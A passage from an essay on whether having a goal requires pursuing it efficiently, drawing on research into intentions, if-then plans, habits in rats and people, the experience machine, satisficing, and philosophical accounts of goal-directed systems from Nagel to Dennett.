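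Later analyses differ on how much behaviour changes when intentions change. Conner and Norman report an analysis of 11 experiments on physical activity, in which intentions changed by 0.45 and behaviour by only 0.15. Another analysis, of 25 experiments on physical activity or healthy eating, found changes of 0.64 in intentions and 0.41 in behaviour.

People fail to act on their intentions for many reasons, including simple forgetting. Sheeran and Webb describe an experiment in which 8% of healthy young adults forgot to do what they had intended after a delay of just five seconds, and 24% forgot when something else divided their attention. Other people remember what they meant to do but miss a brief opportunity to do it, or neglect the preparations. People also persist with hopeless courses of action, such as putting money into a failing shop, a little like the robot that keeps firing at a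 hologram. Intending to give up is often not enough to make them stop.

Many people also skip the second step on Salamon's list. Few monitor how much energy their homes use, check their bank balances regularly or keep track of what they eat. Sheeran and Webb cite an analysis of 138 programmes that got people to track their progress much more often. These programmes changed the behaviour or its results, with an effect size of d = 0.40.

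People can fail to carry out an intention without being inefficient. Conner and Norman note that intentions predict health behaviour less well among people in more deprived circumstances, perhaps because the same goal is harder for them to achieve. A woman who intends to eat more fresh fruit but can't afford it may be making the best use of what she has.

### A plan that takes one sentence

A better test of efficiency is whether people do more of what they want after an intervention that gives them no money, skill or new reason to want it. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer developed a technique that comes close to providing this test. For example, someone who intends to exercise more adds a plan of the form "If I leave work on a Monday, then I will go straight to the pool." The plan ties a particular action to a situation she will recognise, so she doesn't have to decide again when the moment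 comes.

Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation intentions and goal achievement*, combined 94 tests of if-then plans and found an average effect of d = 0.65 on whether people achieved their goals. Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) report that the tests had over 8,000 participants in total.

The estimate has since shrunk. *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) analysed 642 tests and found effects between 0.27 and 0.66 for different kinds of outcome, including thoughts, feelings and behaviour. The Behavioral Scientist gives the paper's overall average as 0.36 and its average for behaviour as 0.27. These figures may still be too high, because researchers are more likely to publish a study if the plans work. One correction for this lowered the overall average only to 0.35, but a stricter one lowered it to 0.15, with a margin from 0.08 to 0.22.

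The last column of the table assumes bell-shaped scores. If the plans had no effect, it would read 50%.

| Estimate | Effect (d) | Share of the comparison group that the average planner outdoes |
|---|---|---|
| 94 tests, 2006 | 0.65 | 74% |
| 642 tests, all outcomes | 0.36 | 64% |
| Behaviour only, from the same analysis | 0.27 | 61% |
| All outcomes, after the stricter correction | 0.15 | 56% |

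Even the lowest estimate suggests that some people already had the goal and the ability to do better, and that making a one-sentence plan was enough to improve their results.

### The rat that no longer wants the pellet

Psychologists who study learning use "goal-directed" in a stricter sense than this report has so far. They call an action goal-directed only if it depends on both the animal's knowledge of what the action brings about and how much the animal wants that result now. When a man who has given up sugar still puts two spoonfuls in his tea, his action isn't goal-directed in this sense, because he does it even though he no longer wants the result.

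Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson devised a test for this in rats, described in *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981). The rats could earn one kind of food by pressing a lever, and they received another kind whatever they did. Adams and Dickinson then made some rats ill after they ate the earned food, and others ill after they ate the free food, until each rat refused the food that had preceded its illness. Finally, they gave the rats the lever again, but no food of either kind.

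The rats that had come to dislike the earned food pressed the lever less. Illness alone can't explain the difference, because both groups had been ill and had come to dislike a food. The rats also couldn't have learned during the test that pressing led to food they disliked, because no pellets came. They must have combined what they remembered about the lever with their new dislike of the food it produced.

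Adams reported in 1982 that longer training could remove this sensitivity. After he made rats dislike the food they had been earning, those that had earned it with 100 presses pressed less, but those that had earned it with 500 carried on. The standard interpretation is that practice had turned the action into a habit, which the sight of the lever could trigger whether or not the rat wanted the food.

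A rat passes this test if it presses less once it dislikes the pellets, even if it is clumsy and takes ten seconds over every press. A practised rat that keeps pressing at top speed after that fails. Habits are often quick and take little effort, which is presumably why animals form them. So even in this strict sense, being goal-directed neither requires efficiency nor follows from it. Being goal-directed does require one kind of competence, the ability to use the means less when the rat no longer wants the end.

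Adler's mutant bacteria, which swam toward galactose, roughly resemble the overtrained rats. But the mutants had never been able to use the sugar, so they had nothing to unlearn.

It has proved surprisingly hard to show the same shift in people. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi, Bernard Balleine and John O'Doherty trained people to press buttons for two snacks, then let them eat one until they were tired of it. People who had trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, while people who had trained for three days did not. But *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), by Sanne de Wit and colleagues, reported five failed attempts to make people less sensitive to an outcome's value by training them for longer. Two repeated the snack experiment, two used tasks in which people acted to avoid something unpleasant, and one tested whether people would mistakenly respond for rewards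 that had lost their value.

In 2022, Eva Pool and colleagues published a preregistered study, with methods and analyses fixed in advance, that they had run in four laboratories. They again found no overall effect of longer training. An exploratory analysis suggested that less stressed people became more habitual with training, while more stressed people seemed habitual from the start. This needs confirming, since the researchers had not planned to test it.

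Time pressure may be part of the explanation. In *Time-Dependent Competition Between Goal-Directed and Habitual Response Preparation*, Robert Hardwick and colleagues (2019) had people practise pressing a particular key for each symbol they saw, then changed the correct key for some of the symbols. People who had practised for days often pressed the old key when they had to answer very quickly, but pressed the new one when they had a little more time. Practice may therefore produce habits that people usually manage to suppress. But this was a different test from the one Adams and Dickinson gave their rats, because Hardwick's team changed the correct action and not the value of its result.

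We should therefore be careful about blaming habit for the gap between intention and behaviour. Sheeran and Webb report that intentions predict habitual behaviour less well than other behaviour, but researchers in that field usually identify a habit by how often and in what settings someone does something. That doesn't establish that the person would keep doing it after they stopped wanting the result. Someone who intends to give up biscuits but eats one every afternoon may be acting from habit, or may still want the biscuit.

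### Do people want the perception or the fact?

Eby's remark applies only to goals that people could meet by disabling their own perception, and the woman who dreads unpaid bills turned out not to have such a goal. Robert Nozick's experience machine is a more general test of whether people have such goals. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined that scientists could stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you were really floating in a tank and didn't know it. Nozick thought that we would refuse to plug in because we want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not merely to have the experience.

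A person's efficiency depends on which goal we assume she has, as it did for Alexander's robot. Suppose a novelist has spent six years on a book. If she wanted the experience of having written a great novel, those years were absurdly inefficient, because Nozick's scientists would have given her that experience with an hour's work. But if she wanted to write the novel, their machine would have achieved nothing.

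People tend to refuse the experience machine. Dan Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, found that 84% of the students he asked would not connect. But some of those who refused gave reasons that had nothing to do with valuing reality, such as a fear that the machine would go wrong.

Felipe De Brigard reversed the question in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). He told students that they were already living in a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. They were about evenly divided when he told them nothing about their real lives. Nearly nine in ten chose to stay when told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and about half still did when told that they were really rich artists in Monaco. The students who stayed can't have cared only about contact with reality, and those who turned down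 Monaco presumably didn't care only about pleasant experiences. Many people seem to be attached to the life they know.

People's answers also depend on how the question is worded. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018), in *Nozick's Experience Machine*, found that under a third of people would use the machine, but about half would take a pill that gave them similar experiences. Weijers removed as many distractions as he could by asking about a stranger who had already spent much of his life in a machine, and opinion was again split almost evenly.

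These surveys weaken Nozick's argument as a proof that reality matters to everyone, but they don't make Eby's example work, because someone can enjoy good experiences and still want particular things to be true for their own sake. A father might have to choose between a pill that will convince him his missing daughter is safe and a rescue that will save her but leave him believing she has died. If he chooses the rescue, his goal was her safety, and he didn't pursue it inefficiently by refusing the pill.

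(There is also something odd about using surveys here. They record what people say they would do, and we have just seen how far that can be from what they do.)

People sometimes do the equivalent of shooting the camera. Sheeran and Webb describe what psychologists call "the ostrich problem", in which people avoid checking their progress because they want to keep thinking well of themselves. A dieter who stays off the scales protects his good opinion of himself with little effort. If that were all he wanted, he would be pursuing his goal efficiently. But if he also wants to lose weight, he has given up information that might have helped him.

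Something similar can happen when people announce their intentions. According to Sheeran and Webb, people become less likely to act on an intention that serves their wish to be a certain kind of person once others notice the intention, because they already feel that they are that kind of person. If a student tells her friends that she is going to be a serious musician and then practises less, the announcement has made her feel like a serious musician without improving her playing. In these real human counterparts to shooting the camera, people achieve the perception rather easily, at the expense of something else they want. The cases therefore don't show that people pursue the perception inefficiently.

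### Competing goals

A person who neglects one goal may be pursuing another. For example, a woman who plans to exercise but helps her brother move house instead may be using her Saturday well. We can't judge her efficiency by the exercise alone.

Competing goals account for part of the gap. Conner and Norman report that conflict with other goals weakened the link between intentions and physical activity in six of nine tests. Sheeran and Webb describe an experiment in which subtly prompting people with the idea of moving fast made them worse at carrying out their intention to drive safely. A competing goal can therefore interfere even if the person would not have chosen to put it first.

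But other goals can't explain every inefficiency. The person who forgets within five seconds isn't pursuing another goal instead. The man who watches *Garfield and Friends* is wasting his time even though the example stipulates that he wants only to be a great comedian. Real people always have other wants, so anyone determined to defend their efficiency could always suggest one more. Any method of inferring goals from what people do needs a way to rule out such suggestions.

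### The cost of thinking

Searching for the best means takes effort, so it can be efficient to stop before finding it. Herbert Simon coined the word "satisficing" for accepting the first option that is good enough. In his account, people decide what would satisfy them and look until they find it. They become more demanding if good options come easily, and less demanding if they don't.

Selling a car shows why this can be sensible. Suppose each buyer is equally likely to offer any amount between £1,000 and £2,000, and each visit costs the seller £20 in time and trouble. She can't go back to an earlier buyer, but there are always more. The table shows how she does on average if she accepts the first offer above a given minimum.

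| Minimum she accepts | Visits | Price | Cost of visits | What she gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1,000 (any offer) | 1 | £1,500 | £20 | £1,480 |
| £1,600 | 2.5 | £1,800 | £50 | £1,750 |
| £1,800 | 5 | £1,900 | £100 | £1,800 |
| £1,900 | 10 | £1,950 | £200 | £1,750 |

The seller's best minimum price is £1,800. If she already has an offer of £1,800, the next buyer has a one-in-five chance of beating it, by £100 on average, so another visit would gain her an average of £20, which is what it costs. She might sell for £1,830 when the next buyer would have paid £1,950. An all-knowing seller would have waited, but she had no reason to. Simon's satisficer can skip these calculations, because she needs only a roughly correct minimum.

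Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply the same reasoning to thinking itself in *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020). They look for the mental strategy, out of those a human brain can carry out, that gives the highest value of

$$\text{expected value of the result} - \text{expected cost of the thinking}$$

This is close to Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality, applied to the brain instead of a machine. It can make some apparent mistakes look reasonable. For example, people who estimate a number after hearing an irrelevant one tend to start from the number they heard and adjust too little. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues argue that stopping early can be the best policy when each further adjustment takes time and improves the answer only slightly.

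This doesn't excuse Salamon's typist, who types for hours a day. Suppose she types for two hours a day and a 30-hour course would double her speed. She would then save an hour a day and make up the time spent on the course in 30 days. A few minutes' arithmetic would have shown her that the course was worth taking. Someone who types for only ten minutes a day may well be right not to take it, because she would save five minutes a day and need 360 days to make up the time.

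If-then plans raise the same difficulty. Writing one sentence takes very little effort, so people who achieve more by writing it were not making the best use of their abilities before. If they had never heard of the technique, they have a fair excuse for not inventing it, since that would have taken a great deal of thought. The excuse is weaker for someone who has missed her swimming class six weeks running and has never asked herself when she is going to pack her towel.

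Lieder and Griffiths offer their approach as a method for explaining behaviour and don't claim that people always make the best use of their minds. If we explained every shortfall by assuming some further mental effort, we could never count anyone as inefficient.

### Goals that people only profess

Maybe the aspiring comedian doesn't really want to be a comedian. He may enjoy cartoons and like telling people at parties that he has an ambition. Salamon's seventh step, making sure that a goal is really your own, allows for this.

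Some failed intentions probably are of this kind, and others fail because people changed their minds. Someone who decided in January to run a marathon but no longer wants to in March is not pursuing that goal badly by skipping training in April. Conner and Norman cite a study in which the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 for people with relatively stable intentions and only 0.27 for people with less stable ones.

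If-then plans are the best evidence that people who pursue a goal inefficiently aren't always pretending to have it. A plan to go to the pool straight after work doesn't give anyone a new reason to like swimming, and anyone who never wanted to swim can ignore it. Sheeran and colleagues found that such plans had larger effects when people were highly motivated to pursue the goal. That would be hard to explain if the people they helped had only been pretending. These people wanted to do something, were able to do it, and would have been less likely to do it without the plan. There may not be many such people, depending on which correction is right, but they are better examples for Eby than people who decline to blind themselves.

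## What is the least a system needs in order to have a goal?

Someone who means to go swimming and forgets still has the goal of swimming. It is harder to say what she has that a stone lacks, and whether a thermostat or a bacterium has it too. The least demanding answers require only that a system move in a certain way. Others require it to represent its goal, have something of its own at stake, or choose its actions for their consequences.

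### Getting back on course

In the mid-twentieth century, several writers tried to define goal-directed behaviour without mentioning minds. The theorist Gerd Sommerhoff and the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel relied on two features, persistence and plasticity. A system is persistent if it returns to its course after a disturbance. It is plastic if it can reach the same end from different starting points or by different routes. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, give the example of a student walking to a lecture. She carries on after stopping to greet a friend, which shows persistence, and she gets to the lecture whether she starts from her room or the dining hall, which shows plasticity.

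Tugby, in *Teleology* (2024), sets out Nagel's more exact version. Suppose one part of a system changes in a way that would, by itself, take the system out of a certain state. The system is directed toward that state if its other parts then change so as to keep it there or bring it back. Nagel's example was the blood of mammals, which is about 90% water. When an animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood, and its muscles change how fast they release water into it, until the blood is back near 90%.

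This answer covers kidneys, torpedoes and students. Anyone can test for it by disturbing a system and watching what happens, without knowing how the system works inside. Unfortunately, it also covers a ball in a bowl, which rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the side and rolls back if we push it. Similarly, when it is 0 °C outside, the room with a constant 1,600-watt heater returns to 16 °C from any starting temperature, although nothing in it regulates the temperature.

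On the same freezing day, the room with the thermostat also returns to 16 °C from above and below, so a simple test of persistence and plasticity would identify its goal as 16 °C instead of 20 °C. Bedau makes a similar objection about malfunctioning systems in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. If damaged kidneys held an animal's blood steadily at 80% water, we would have to conclude that they now had the goal of 80%. A system can therefore pass the test however slow or wasteful it is, but the test makes it hard to say that a system always falls short of its goal.

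### Nagel's extra requirement

To exclude the ball, Nagel added that the variables controlling a goal-directed system must be independent. This means that, within limits, any value of one could occur at the same moment as any value of the others.

His example was the Watt governor, a device with spinning arms that regulates a steam engine. As the engine speeds up, the arms spread and reduce the supply of steam. If someone disconnects the governor, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms, because no law of nature connects the two and they correspond only when an engineer joins them. Likewise, if we cut a thermostat's wires, the heater in a room at 17 °C can be on or off. But the ball's position in the bowl fixes the force that pulls it back, so the two can't be made to vary independently.

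The philosopher Patrick Suppes, in his *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited and Other Essays*, thought all three of Nagel's requirements were reasonable. Bedau argued that the independence requirement fails however we interpret it.

| What the requirement might be | Bedau's objection |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables affect the system | A pendulum on a rubber band passes, because the temperature changes the length of the band |
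| At least two independent forces restore the system | A steel pendulum above a magnet passes |
| The restoring forces are independent but coordinated | The kidneys and muscles fail, because each responds only to the blood |
| The restoring forces are independent of the disturbing forces | Most goal-directed systems fail, because their responses match the disturbances |
| The same, apart from any match that the system itself produces | A marble in a bowl passes, because the match disappears if we smash the bowl |

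Making a system more complex doesn't give it a goal either. Bedau imagines a pendulum that hangs from a balloon and whose length depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The pendulum still has no goal, even though the causes of its movement are intricate and indirect.

The objection about the smashed bowl seems to me the weakest. After someone unhitches a governor, the engine's speed and the spread of the arms can vary separately, but after someone smashes a bowl, there is no restoring force left to vary. Nagel could therefore insist that a goal-directed system contains a response that could have been connected differently.

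Another option is to count the ball as goal-directed to a very low degree. Tugby asks why we shouldn't, since it copes with a few disturbances and a homing missile copes with many. If goal-directedness comes in degrees, the term can apply to nearly everything and still be useful, just as "heavy" is useful although every object has some weight. This answers Nagel's fear that such a broad term would be superfluous. But it doesn't solve the problem of the damaged kidneys, which may hold the wrong level very persistently.

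Nagel himself wasn't sure how firm the distinction between goal-directed systems and others was. Suppes's *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* includes a passage noting that physicists before Newton thought falling bodies and rising smoke were goal-directed, because each was heading for its natural place. The passage leaves open whether our own way of dividing systems always has an objective basis.

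### Optimising systems

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimising system in terms very close to persistence and plasticity. Such a system tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from any point in a much larger set, which Flint calls the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when disturbed. One of his examples is a group of builders sealed in a chamber with materials, food and a blueprint. If we take down a wall at night, they rebuild it the next day.

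Another is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess x and repeatedly replaces it with

$$x - 0.001 \times 4x(x^2 - 2)$$

From 1, the guess rises to 1.004 and keeps rising toward the square root of two. If someone changes it to 3 while the program is running, the next guess is 2.916, and the guesses continue to fall toward the same value. Some starting numbers don't lead there, although Flint claims that they all do. From −1 the guess goes to minus the square root of two, from 0 it never changes, and from 100 it keeps growing in magnitude. The basin is therefore smaller than Flint thought, but this doesn't affect his definition, since he expects every basin to have an edge.

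Efficiency doesn't affect whether something is an optimising system. Near the answer, the program halves its error about every 43 steps. Replacing 0.001 with 0.0001 would increase that to about 430 steps, but the program would have the same target and still meet the definition.

Flint accepts that a ball in a valley is an optimising system, though a weak one, because a barrier across the slope would stop it. A robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over the barrier, so the combined system is more robust. Flint also asks whether a tiny change could give a system a new target. Changing a few entries in the robot's memory would make it take the ball elsewhere, but we would have to reshape the valley to redirect the ball alone. Turning a thermostat's dial is a similarly small change. This test distinguishes thermostats from balls more neatly than Nagel's independence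 does, but passing it can't be a requirement for having a goal if bacteria have goals. Flint's own intermediate case is a tree, whose leaves would change shape only if someone altered the genes in all its cells.

He doesn't offer his definition as an account of goals. He counts a tree as an optimising system but not a goal-directed agent. A reviewer on the forum where he posted the essay objected that the definition also covers epidemics and runaway global warming. The reviewer thought an agent must also be able to learn what kind of world it is in. Another reader raised the opposite problem, that the definition may exclude a program that solves an equation in a single step. Such a program seems to optimise, but it never moves gradually toward anything. According to *Defining optimization*, researchers who study the theory of agents still have no accepted formal definition of an optimising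 system.

### Does roundabout behaviour count for less?

Even a system that moves at random can reach a target from many starting points. On an unbounded line or flat grid, a random walker will eventually reach any given point, though it may take an enormously long time. Its ideal accomplishment is perfect even though it has no goal. Lee and McShea therefore measure persistence and plasticity in ways that account for success by chance.

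Their measure of persistence is

$$P = \frac{G/N - R}{1 - R}$$

where G/N is the share of a system's moves that take it closer to the goal, and R is the share we would expect by chance. A random mover scores 0 and one that always gets closer scores 1. To measure plasticity, they find how much further a system travels, on average, for each extra metre between its starting point and the goal, and divide 1 by the result. A system that goes straight to its goal scores 1.

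They imagine two people, one who always has his goal in mind but pursues it badly, and another who seldom thinks about hers but makes great progress when she does. Invented figures show how much the two measures can differ. A man crosses a field to a gate 100 metres away in one-metre steps, each of which brings him only 10 centimetres closer. A woman makes 80 one-centimetre shuffles, half of them toward the gate, and 20 five-metre leaps straight at it. The scores depend on the assumption that each would cross a larger or smaller field in the same way.

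| | Moves that get closer | Distance travelled | Persistence | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man | 1,000 out of 1,000 | 1,000 metres | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| The woman | 60 out of 100 | 100.8 metres | 0.2 | 0.99 |

Lee and McShea's plasticity is a measure of efficiency, so on their account the man's roundabout route makes him less goal-directed in one respect, though he is as goal-directed as possible in the other. They set no minimum score for having a goal.

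They applied both measures to *E. coli* swimming toward α-methylaspartate. Through most of the channel, its persistence was only about 0.04, meaning about 52 of every 100 moves went up the gradient. Its plasticity was 0.71 or 0.50, depending on where they set the finishing line. They also ran 40 trials in which a person searched a metal plate with one finger for a hidden heat source. Up to about 30 centimetres from the heat, his persistence was between 0.08 and 0.47, but his plasticity was only 0.18.

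Lee and McShea warn against comparing the two species, since the tasks were so different, but they conclude that persistence and plasticity are partly independent. The bacterium is poor evidence for this. If 52 of every 100 equal moves go up the gradient and the other 48 go down, a cell advances four moves for every hundred it makes, so on average its path should be about 25 times as long as the distance it covers. That would give a plasticity of about 0.04. The measured figures are far higher, probably because Lee and McShea could use only the few tracks that reached the line during filming, and these are likely to be unusually direct. They doubted that leaving out the other tracks had biased the result.

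### The mouse that isn't there

In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler argued against the idea that signals from the goal must guide purposeful behaviour. His example was a cat crouching at an empty mouse hole, where there is no mouse to send signals. Scheffler called this the problem of the missing goal-object. Lee and McShea mention his other examples, the Holy Grail and the philosopher's stone, which people searched for although they didn't exist.

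The usual solution is to say that something inside the cat represents catching a mouse, and that this guides what the cat does whether or not there is a mouse to catch. Representation also allows for goals that nobody could achieve. People tried for centuries to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compasses, until a proof in 1882 established that it can't be done. They had no tendency to arrive at such a square, but they knew what they were trying to draw. So a system can represent a goal and pursue it without succeeding or being efficient.

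The cat example alone doesn't force us to accept this solution. In recent work, McShea explains goal-directed behaviour by a "field", the conditions outside a system that guide it, such as a chemical gradient or a scent. Yesterday's mouse may have left enough scent to keep the cat at the hole today. It is much harder to find a field that guided people in their search for the Holy Grail, unless we count the stories they had heard. But those stories could guide only someone who understood them.

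How much this answer requires depends on what counts as a representation. A thermostat's dial represents 20 °C in a modest sense, because it determines which temperature the system works toward even if the room never reaches it. If that is enough, thermostats represent their goals. *E. coli* probably doesn't, because it has no set point for attractant and nothing in the cell seems to represent a destination or a target amount. Anyone more confident that bacteria have goals than that thermostats do should find this result hard to accept.

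A representation isn't enough by itself either. In one version of Alexander's story, the robot's intelligent module may well represent a world without blue, but the module doesn't control the laser. A representation has to guide behaviour, and in the right direction. The cat can represent a dog as well as a mouse, but it runs away from the dog. To explain why the mouse is its goal and the dog isn't, we have to mention that the cat's behaviour tends to bring it closer to mice and further from dogs, which is the behaviour that representation was supposed to explain.

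### Something to lose

The philosopher Hans Jonas accused the founders of cybernetics of confusing things that serve a purpose with things that have one. If a room gets cold, the householder suffers but the thermostat doesn't, and Jonas thought this sort of difference was fundamental. A living thing has to keep taking in matter and energy to go on existing, so what happens to it can be good or bad for it, whereas a machine can be switched off for a year without harm.

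In *Defining Agency* (2009), Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde similarly argue that an agent marks itself off from its surroundings, is itself a source of activity, and regulates that activity by a norm that comes from the way it maintains itself. A bacterium qualifies because it builds its membrane and flagella from what it takes in, and swims in a way that generally helps it to keep doing so. A thermostat does not qualify, because someone else made it and chose its standard of success.

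The great advantage of such a norm is that it explains how a system can go wrong. Kidneys that hold the blood at 80% water are failing rather than pursuing a new goal, because the animal is worse off.

Bedau reached a related conclusion from his pendulums. He thought they were not goal-directed because they lacked value. He imagined an animal that keeps its balance using a marble in a bowl-shaped organ. The marble rolls exactly as it would in a kitchen bowl, but its rolling now benefits the animal, so it is part of a goal-directed system. Bedau is less strict than Jonas and allows the benefit to go to a user, so a steam engine's governor qualifies because it benefits the people who run the engine.

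Bedau's animal example doesn't quite show that value gives a marble a goal. Tugby observes that a coat peg has a function in our activities without being complex enough to pursue anything. Likewise, the marble may have a function while only the animal has a goal. Bedau also needs to explain which things can benefit, but he leaves this to a theory of value that he doesn't give. He thinks a plant has interests and the whirlpool in a draining bath has none, even though both need a supply of water to continue.

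People are a harder case for this answer than whirlpools are. A hunger striker who wants a law changed clearly has a goal, and he pursues it by starving himself. If the norm is to keep his body going, his refusal to eat is a mistake. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, broaden what a system maintains to include the organisation of its ways of sensing and acting, and the identity that depends on them. On this view, the hunger striker might be preserving his identity as a campaigner. This is plausible, but if we can redescribe any self-destructive act as preserving someone's identity, the norm no longer rules out much.

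Barandiaran and Rama also list three requirements for genuine goal-directed behaviour. The system must begin an action in relation to a goal. It must adjust the action to disturbances or try a different strategy. And it must end the action sensibly, by recognising success and moving on, persisting for the sake of the goal, or giving up coherently. Alexander's robot does badly here because it does the same thing next whether or not a shot worked.

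None of this requires efficiency. It does require some overall success, because a living thing that always failed to maintain itself would soon die, but a single action can fail completely. When *E. coli* swims toward α-methylaspartate, it gets almost nothing that helps it survive. On this view, we can call that a mistake without denying that the cell has goals.

### Choosing an action for its result

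Several commenters on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* denied that the robot was a consequentialist, meaning a system that predicts what would follow from each of its possible actions and chooses between them on that basis. One commenter pointed out that the robot has no model of the world to make such predictions with, so it doesn't steer the world toward any particular outcome when its circumstances change.

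This answer is attractive because it separates acting for the sake of a result from merely producing it. Another commenter described the difference in terms of means and ends. A system with a goal varies its means while its end stays much the same, and it often prepares the means before it needs them. For example, a woman packs her towel the night before her swimming class because she will need it the next day. The psychologists' test with the lever and the pellets depends on the same idea.

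One answer is that a system needs only to choose its actions for their predicted results. Such a system can still be very bad at achieving its goal. Wei Dai's version of the blue-minimising robot fires at a hologram for ever, but it has a goal by this standard because it chooses each shot for its predicted result. Alexander's robot doesn't choose its shots this way, so by the same standard it has no goal.

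A system seems to have a goal if the results it predicts affect what it does. A stricter definition, under which it must choose the action it predicts will be best, would require it to be efficient by its own estimate. That would exclude a woman who sells her car to the first buyer offering £1,800 without looking for the best possible price, even though she too chooses for the consequences.

Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), a series of essays about advanced AI, contains a longer list of criteria. A system is more of an agent with goals if:

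- it understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world (self-awareness);
- it considers a wide range of plans, including long ones (planning);
- it judges plans by the value of their outcomes (consequentialism);
- its choices take account of effects that are far away or a long time off (scale);
- it is unified in carrying out the plan it judges best (coherence);
- it adapts its plans when circumstances change (flexibility).

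Ngo treats each of these as a matter of degree and doesn't present the list as a precise definition. It would make a poor one, because a toddler who pulls a cushion aside to get a biscuit has a goal but would score poorly on nearly all of them. The person who forgets her swimming class lacks some coherence, since her judgement about the best plan doesn't control what she does. The list describes the kind of agent whose goals could matter a great deal to other people, and having a goal requires less than that.

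*Carving teleology at its joints* (2024) also treats goal-directedness as coming in degrees, or at least in several kinds. It distinguishes these kinds by the "temporal depth" of a system's model, roughly the stretch of time the model covers. A person saving for retirement would then be goal-directed in a different way from an animal that anticipates only the next few seconds.

Habit is the hardest case for the view that having a goal requires a model of consequences. A woman who has driven home from work for ten years may make every turn without comparing outcomes, yet she surely has the goal of getting home. A defender of the view could reply that she would compare outcomes if she found the road closed. But this reply requires only that she be able to choose actions for their results, not that she do so whenever she has the goal.

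### Five systems compared

The table applies each answer to the systems discussed so far. "Representation" means a representation that guides behaviour, and the robot is Alexander's basic version.

| What a goal requires | Ball in a bowl | Thermostat | Robot | Bacterium | Person | Does it demand success or efficiency? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence and plasticity | Yes | Yes | Yes, in ordinary surroundings | Yes, weakly | Yes | Some success, since the system must tend toward the goal |
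| The same, with Nagel's independence | No | Yes | Yes, in ordinary surroundings | Yes, weakly | Yes | Some success, as above |
| A representation of the goal | No | Only if a set point counts | No | Probably not | Yes | Neither |
| A norm based on self-maintenance | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Some success overall, but not in each action |
| A model of consequences that guides choice | No | No | No | No | Yes | Neither, unless the system must choose what it predicts is best |

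The answers can't be placed on a single scale, because a thermostat may represent its goal without having a norm of its own, whereas a bacterium has such a norm but may not represent its goal. People who disagree about which of the two has a goal may therefore be looking for different things, and better performance by either system wouldn't settle their disagreement. Even if a thermostat held a room at exactly 20 °C, nothing would be at stake for it, and a bacterium could swim straight to its food without representing its destination.

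## How badly can a system pursue a goal and still have it?

Under all the accounts above, an extremely wasteful bacterium or a forgetful person can still have goals. But some philosophers have argued that anything with beliefs and desires must be fairly rational, because otherwise nobody could work out what it believed or wanted. If they are right, there is a limit to how badly someone can pursue a goal and still have it.

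### Why interpretation seems to need rationality

A woman at a bus stop holds out her arm as a bus approaches. We suppose that she wants the bus to stop and believes that drivers stop for people who do this. But if people were just as likely to do what they thought would frustrate their desires, she might equally want the bus to drive past. To infer any desire from her behaviour, we have to assume that her actions make some sense given her beliefs.

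The philosopher Donald Davidson relied on this assumption in his principle of charity. He held that an interpreter should treat other people, as far as possible, as having mostly true and consistent beliefs and acting reasonably on them. He thought an interpreter could not understand anyone without doing this.

Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, quotes Davidson's remark that we are committed to finding "a large degree of rationality and consistency" in people, and argues that Davidson went on to demand more than that. Davidson doubted that anything could clearly convince us that a man preferred a to b, b to c, and c to a at the same time. Cherniak replies that people's preferences often are inconsistent. For example, a man choosing between three flats might prefer the cheap one to the large one, the large one to the central one, and the central one to the cheap one, because he thinks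 of something different in each comparison.

Daniel Dennett, whose intentional stance treats a system as a rational agent, also set a high standard. He wrote that the more irrationality we find in something, the less reason we have to attribute any beliefs to it. He thought we would have to stop talking about beliefs to predict what people actually do, including their mistakes, and instead consider how people are designed or what they are physically made of.

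### The wrong change

In 1981 another philosopher, Stephen Stich, objected that we readily understand people who reason badly. Suppose a traveller sees that his train leaves at 14.10, miscalculates that this means ten past four, and arrives at the station two hours late. We still know what he believed and wanted, and his mistake explains why he arrived when he did. Nobody is perfectly rational, so if having beliefs and desires required perfect rationality, nobody would have them.

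Dennett replied in "Making Sense of Ourselves", published the same year. He said he used "rational" loosely, as a general term of approval for good thinking, and denied that it meant being perfectly logical. He also argued that mistakes are harder to describe than they seem. In his example, a boy at a lemonade stand charges 12 cents a glass, takes a quarter and gives 11 cents change. If the customer points this out, we expect the boy to be surprised and hand over another two cents, because we assume he believed he had given the right change. But it is hard to say which false belief led to the mistake, because the boy may know that 25 minus 12 is 13 and that a dime and a penny make 11. Dennett thought there might be no precise answer, and that we might have to explain the slip by how the boy's mind works rather than by his reasons.

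Dennett may be right about the slip, but his example doesn't show that having a goal requires efficiency. We expect the boy to hand over the two cents because we think he was trying to give the right change, even though he failed. We would stop thinking that if he gave out random amounts all afternoon and shrugged when customers complained.

### Some, but not necessarily all

Cherniak tried to say how much rationality is enough. He called an action "apparently appropriate" if, according to the agent's beliefs, it would tend to satisfy the agent's desires. His minimal condition is that an agent with a particular set of beliefs and desires would attempt "some, but not necessarily all, of those actions which are apparently appropriate".

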